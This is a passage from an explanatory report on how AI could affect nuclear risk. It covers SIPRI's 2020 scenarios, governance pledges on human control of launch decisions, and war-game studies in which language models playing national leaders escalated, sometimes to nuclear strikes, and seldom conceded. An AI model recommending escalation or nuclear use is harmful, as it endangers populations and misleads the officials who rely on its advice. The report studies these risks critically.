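The report borrows a scenario from a 2019 article by Mark Fitzpatrick in which someone fakes evidence that chemical or biological weapons have killed American soldiers in Syria. American doctrine might permit a nuclear response, and people on social media begin to ask whether one is coming. Further fakes then suggest that the United States has put its nuclear forces on high alert, which encourages other states to raise their own alert levels.

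Boulanin and colleagues doubted that this would lead to nuclear use, because nuclear-armed states should have the intelligence resources to expose the fakes eventually. They also thought that few groups could attempt it, because it would require technical expertise and data to make the fakes and an effective campaign to spread them. Some participants suggested that Jaish-e-Mohammed, an armed group with a reported interest in keeping India and Pakistan hostile, might have a motive, but it was debatable whether the group had the skill.

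The judgement about skill is out of date. In 2026, people without technical training can produce convincing video from a written description and imitate a voice from a short recording. Spreading a fake widely and getting a government to act on it are still harder, and intelligence agencies can still check what their own forces are doing. But exposing a fake "eventually" may be too late when leaders have minutes to decide. Indian and Pakistani participants pointed out that states would not be equally prepared, and that a crisis could begin even if only one of them believed a fake.

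The quantity of information may matter as much as its quality. Slovic and Lin (2026) warned in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

### Choosing to use nuclear weapons

The workshops examined two ways AI might contribute to a deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons. In the first, software searches intercepted messages, satellite images and other intelligence and predicts that an enemy is preparing a surprise attack, so the government strikes first.

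Participants found many flaws in this scenario. A Russian expert questioned whether anyone could build such a system, because no state has carried out a nuclear attack since 1945, so software has no records of the warning signs to learn from. Engineers would have to use war games, which are simpler than reality, and their national assumptions could shape how the software weighed an adversary's actions. Even if the system seemed to work, participants expected leaders to seek confirmation from human sources, and possibly to wait until sensors detected a launch.

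General-purpose language models have weakened part of this objection. An official can now give one a set of intelligence reports, ask whether an attack is coming, and usually get a fluent answer, although nobody has trained the model on records of nuclear attacks. But the same lack of data means nobody can measure how often such answers are right, so the case against acting on them remains.

Several participants found it more credible that a state might use nuclear weapons to make up for conventional weakness. AI has a secondary role in this scenario, as one of several technologies that could widen the gap between two states' conventional forces. The states would also have to be in a deep crisis already, if not at war.

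### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2023, researchers have observed how AI systems behave in simulated crises, usually by putting a language model in the position of a national leader or adviser. SIPRI's scenarios did not consider this role. The experiments are relevant because officials may use such models to assess a crisis or draft options, and automation bias could then give the output more influence than anyone intended.

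*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2024) reported that all five models tested in a war game escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Arms races tended to develop, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

For *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games in pairs, as the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out strategic nuclear war.

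At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a time limit.

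Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent saw the action without knowing that it was unintended. This rule caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, and Gemini chose the third. In one of the accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into an all-out attack.

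The 95% figure is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real government. The scenarios were designed to create pressure, and in some the model was told that its opportunity might not come again. The game rewarded winning, and its invented leaders included one with a high tolerance for risk. There were only 21 games, with no human players for comparison. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

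A larger experiment found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, half of them about escalation. They varied the real country each model advised and the framing of the situation, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its responses. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

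The two results differ partly because Payne's tournament counts whole games and the other result counts single answers. A game in the tournament involved about 31 choices on average. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently of its earlier choices, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in 31 choices would be roughly 47% (1 − 0.98³¹). The tournament's rate was still much higher, which the pressure built into the games could plausibly explain.

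Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models received the same history of a fictional dispute in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

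The models were most likely to choose a nuclear threat or strike when advising North Korea (31% on average, compared with about 10% for the United States). They may be repeating what foreign analysts have written about the country, or reflecting real differences in nuclear doctrine. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, so its result does not support the workshops' worries about North Korea.

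The study was also limited because the models answered single multiple-choice questions in English, could not negotiate conditionally or ask for more information, and were not compared with human experts. In a separate study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. All of these experiments used models older than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

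Researchers do not yet know why the models escalate. League and Dawson (2026) treated this as an open question in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* after running a war game between two AI-played nuclear states with a border dispute. Matlin (2026) argued in *Position* that such games are useful for exposing failures in AI advisers but should not inform military planning or crisis decisions without an auditable case that they are safe. When a model both plays a state and decides what happens next, its own output can produce the escalation that appears to be a finding of the game.

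The experiments give a concrete reason to distrust a language model's advice in a nuclear crisis. They do not test the workshops' scenarios about false alarms or misread vehicles, and they cannot show whether a leader would follow the advice.

### Whether AI alone could trigger nuclear use

Boulanin and colleagues concluded that, in the political conditions of 2020, it was hard to imagine AI alone being the deciding trigger for nuclear use. Several destabilising developments would have to coincide. Political tension, a lack of communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much as the technology. Most of their scenarios depend on a crisis already under way, forces on alert or a government that fails to pass on a warning.

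SIPRI's view that AI alone is unlikely to trigger a nuclear war leaves open how much AI adds to the danger. Wars seldom have a single cause, so AI could make nuclear war considerably more likely even if it is very unlikely to start one by itself. Slovic and Lin sounded more alarmed, warning that current systems could trigger nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots and speeding up escalation. But the danger they described also works through human decisions, so their warning is compatible with SIPRI's view.

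## The recommendations and what governments have done since

Most of the workshops' scenarios depended on how long leaders had to decide and whether rivals could talk to each other, so the 2020 report's recommendations address people and governments as much as software. Boulanin and colleagues sorted the risks into three levels because each calls for different measures.

| Level | Examples of risks | Examples of measures |
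|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Unpredictable machine learning, unreliable autonomy, vulnerability to hacking and false data | National certification of AI safety; joint work on testing methods |
| Military AI | Faster warfare, misread intentions, weaker human control, acquisition by armed groups | Training for operators; a named official contact for military AI policy |
| AI in nuclear systems | Doubts about second-strike capability, accidental escalation, arms races | Lower alert levels; a commitment to keep launch decisions in human hands |

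Governments cannot deal with the general risks alone, because companies and universities develop much of the technology. Progress at one level also helps at the others. If engineers could predict when a machine-learning program will fail, early-warning centres would benefit as well as civilian users.

A government can quickly adopt a safeguard on its own, but it can drop it just as quickly, and its rivals may not follow. A treaty carries more authority, but negotiations can take decades and end in terms weak enough for everyone to accept. Boulanin and colleagues saw confidence-building measures as a useful compromise. These measures, such as sharing information or holding talks, reduce mistrust between states and need not be legally binding.

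Finding a forum for negotiations was harder. The team considered the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, the only suitable one in the UN. The committee can set up groups of government experts and draft resolutions, which do not bind states but can influence what they regard as acceptable. The Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked body in Geneva that works by consensus, had achieved nothing substantial in two decades. Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, already had crowded agendas, and attending diplomats might lack technical expertise.

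The report recommended four steps, which governments could take in sequence or in parallel: raise awareness of the risks, increase transparency about AI, solve shared problems together, and agree limits on AI in the nuclear sphere.

### Awareness and transparency

Raising awareness was meant to give all sides a common vocabulary and an equal sense of the danger. Governments have since discussed the subject much more. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a SIPRI paper published in March, describes summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023 and 2024. The United States also initiated talks on AI in nuclear command and control among the five nuclear weapon states that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). But those talks leave out India, Israel,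 North Korea and Pakistan, and the five-power process has stalled since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Governments still lack a common vocabulary. According to Su, Wan and colleagues' October 2025 SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers in China mainly to software and applications, while in the United States it also covers the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, and directing forces.

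Boulanin and colleagues grouped transparency measures by the three levels of risk. For AI in general, a government could publish a national strategy. For military AI, it could publish its rules for autonomous weapons, as the US Department of Defense has done, or list its research projects, as DARPA does on its website. For nuclear weapons, it could explain how AI fits into its modernisation plans and guarantee that it will not fully automate launch decisions. It could also tell rivals about harmless activities that might look threatening, such as a seabed survey.

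Disclosure matters because outsiders cannot see the software, which also makes it hard for a rival to check that a disclosure is true.

Since 2020, governments have revealed more about military AI in general than about AI in nuclear forces. The United Kingdom published a defence AI strategy in 2022, and the United States updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. But when a member of the House of Lords asked in 2025 about AI in nuclear command and control, the British defence ministry replied that research into the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way. Su and colleagues found that the structure of these systems remained opaque across the nuclear-armed states.

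### Solving problems together

The report suggested that academics first hold informal dialogues, officials then join them to turn ideas into policy, and governments finally negotiate measures. States could jointly develop tests to certify that AI systems are safe, or ways to keep terrorists from misusing them. The report described cooperation on identification systems for underwater vehicles as less likely, although such systems could prevent the sort of misunderstanding near Murmansk that workshop participants imagined. A missile submarine could not safely broadcast its identity, so the systems would suit surveillance drones better.

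The most relevant recent step came during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. According to the official Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected the two sides to meet by November.

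Such a channel could help in a crisis if the owner of a malfunctioning drone promptly used it to admit the fault. But the Chinese list did not define an AI incident or mention AI in nuclear forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The channel also does not cover relations between Russia and the West, which seemed the most dangerous to the workshop participants.

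### Safeguards for warning and command systems

A government can adopt technical and organisational safeguards without waiting for its rivals. Boulanin and colleagues drew most of theirs from past false alarms and accidents:

- Keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the link between them.
- Allow only humans to authorise a launch, and never on the basis of a single source of information.
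- Use several types of sensor and different recognition algorithms. If the algorithms use machine learning, train them on different data.
- Have trained analysts check the output, and compare it with human intelligence.
- Test new systems to find their limits, and design displays that help operators understand what is happening.
- Train operators thoroughly, and spread decisions across the chain of command.

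The last two items reflect the Patriot accidents of 2003, in which human supervision was not enough. Automation often increases the need for training, because an operator must understand both the situation and how the machine can fail.

The report also advised states to keep machine learning out of the most critical parts of their nuclear forces, especially command and control, until engineers have reliable methods for testing it. This condition may be impossible to meet in full because, although better methods could expose more faults, engineers would still lack recordings of real nuclear attacks to test a system against.

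Most of these safeguards take time. An officer who waits for a second sensor, an analyst and a superior may use up the few minutes available to a state that plans to launch on warning. The value of the safeguards therefore depends partly on how quickly leaders believe they must respond.

### Lower alert levels and no-first-use

Taking weapons off high alert would give leaders more time. In 2020 China, India and Pakistan reportedly stored their warheads apart from their missiles and would have needed at least a few days to launch, although this was changing as they developed nuclear forces at sea. Boulanin and colleagues wanted Russia and the United States to lower their alert levels too, but considered this unrealistic at the time.

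*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* also favoured a no-first-use policy for every nuclear-armed state, not just China and India. Some workshop participants, notably from Russia and the United States, disagreed that universal adoption would be good for stability. The report described it as highly unlikely that Russia, the United States, France or the United Kingdom would seriously consider such a policy. The views of allies in Europe and East Asia constrained the United States, and statements from China and India had raised doubts about how long they would keep their pledges.

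A no-first-use pledge would give rivals less reason to fire early in a crisis, if they believed it. It would do less to prevent a launch after a false alarm, because the government that launched would think it was retaliating. Lower alert levels address this error more directly, so they are the better remedy for faulty AI in early warning.

States appear to have moved in the opposite direction. Su and colleagues concluded that states with launch-on-warning postures seemed to be growing more committed to them. The United States has said that China may be adopting such a posture, and a retired Chinese officer wrote in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. India keeps some missiles in canisters, which let it fit warheads in advance. The researchers had not found a direct link between AI and these efforts.

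Arms control has weakened as well. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, because the two governments had already used the one extension it allowed. It did not cover AI, but it provided for inspections and data exchanges, which an agreement on AI would also need.

### A ban on fully automated launch

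Workshop participants generally thought it was too early for a new arms control agreement. Most also rejected general limits on developing military AI, because the technology has many uses and changes quickly. Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which began in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had shown how hard it was for states to define what they wanted to prohibit.

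But using AI to fully automate nuclear command and control made every participant uncomfortable. They objected on moral grounds and thought it would greatly increase the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. Boulanin and colleagues therefore thought states might agree to outlaw it. States would also give up little under a ban, because they could still use AI for the other military purposes they valued.

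Verification would be the main obstacle. Inspectors would have to read a system's code to confirm that it had no automatic launch mode, and a nuclear-armed state would be unlikely to let them. Even if it did, it could change the code after they left. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* suggested that the agreement might have to do without verification, like the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972. That treaty is a discouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

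A government may also want such a system as insurance against an attack on its leaders, even if it has to keep the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimetr. A ban without verification would therefore restrain governments that already dislike the idea, but it might not stop an insecure government that wanted this protection.

The report also suggested that states limit how they use AI. For example, they could keep autonomous surveillance vehicles out of certain areas or agree not to use AI in cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Rules about where vehicles go are easier to check than rules about code, although underwater vehicles would still be hard to detect.

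In their March paper, Su and colleagues reinforced the warning about verification. AI does not necessarily change a weapon's physical appearance, and they judged the access needed for verification "practically impossible", even between cooperating states. Their October report nevertheless proposed an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, since no such system was thought to be in operation yet. The ban might have to cover every vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because states could otherwise avoid it by calling their systems conventional.

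### Pledges on human control

Governments have made political pledges instead of negotiating a ban. The table lists the main steps since 2020.

| Date | Step | Participants | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Joint paper for the NPT review conference | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | More than 60 countries, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States | The same actions as the 2022 paper |
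| November 2024 | Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | 118 states in favour, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
| November 2026 | Understanding between Donald Trump and Xi | United States, China | Military decisions that use AI |

The 2022 pledge is broader than the Biden–Xi statement. Suppose software combines radar and satellite data, detects what appears to be an attack and gives a president three possible responses. If the president chooses one, a human has made the decision, which fits the Biden–Xi statement. The 2022 pledge also requires human control over actions critical to "informing" that choice, so it could require someone to check the software's finding first.

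The United States included the 2022 wording in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before launching the declaration that November. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons feared that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The General Assembly's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), may avoid this problem. It begins by reaffirming that only eliminating nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them. Its main demand, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

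The resolution came through the First Committee, the forum that Boulanin and colleagues had favoured. But every nuclear weapon state abstained or voted against it, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. RSIS still saw the resolution as a platform for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, described it as a cautious step that rivalry and uneven commitments would limit.

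The United States voted against the resolution despite its earlier pledges. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* linked the vote to the Trump administration's opposition to global AI rules. The General Assembly also adopted a wider resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea were among the five countries that voted against it, according to United Nations records.

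The latest understanding is the least precise. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

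These steps resemble SIPRI's recommendations, but the 2020 report did not necessarily cause them. Boulanin and colleagues had already inferred from statements on autonomous weapons that governments saw a need for human control over nuclear launch. Su and colleagues also found that the talks on autonomous weapons had shaped the later debate. The report may have helped spread the idea, but governments were discussing it before 2020.

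### What counts as human control

The two SIPRI papers of 2025 raise the more basic objection that states endorse human control without agreeing on what it means. A "human in the loop" usually has to approve a machine's action before it happens, while a "human on the loop" watches the machine and can stop it. Both arrangements could count as human control, but an operator with only seconds to intervene may have little real influence.

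National positions also differ. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all critical steps in a president's nuclear decisions, but for other weapons it requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". In talks on autonomous weapons, the United Kingdom argued that human involvement should vary with the circumstances, while Russia rejected discussion of "meaningful" control. The commander of Russia's nuclear missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His statement leaves open what Russia might do when the technology improves. Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea.

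A precise definition would not remove automation bias, which could leave leaders with formal authority but little independent judgement.

In March, Su and colleagues proposed governing AI in nuclear forces at two levels. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then identify the systems in which AI worried them most and set technical limits for each, which they could update as the technology changed. They would not have to agree on a general definition of AI, but they would have to discuss how their most secret systems work.

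The October report added measures that would require less disclosure. States could set up hotlines for incidents involving AI, which might be especially useful to India and Pakistan. They could also agree rules of conduct for AI-enabled vehicles, modelled on the American–Soviet agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). Such rules govern behaviour that the other side can often observe, so they avoid much of the problem of inspecting code.

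In March 2025, SIPRI's researchers thought that a separate body for AI and nuclear weapons could eventually be valuable, but by October they considered it unrealistic because of poor relations between states and unequal technology. They recommended using existing meetings in the short term, including REAIM and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an American initiative that brings together officials from more than 40 states. Unlike the five-power talks, the initiative includes nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, but the researchers did not expect it to reach a consensus because its members' views are so diverse.
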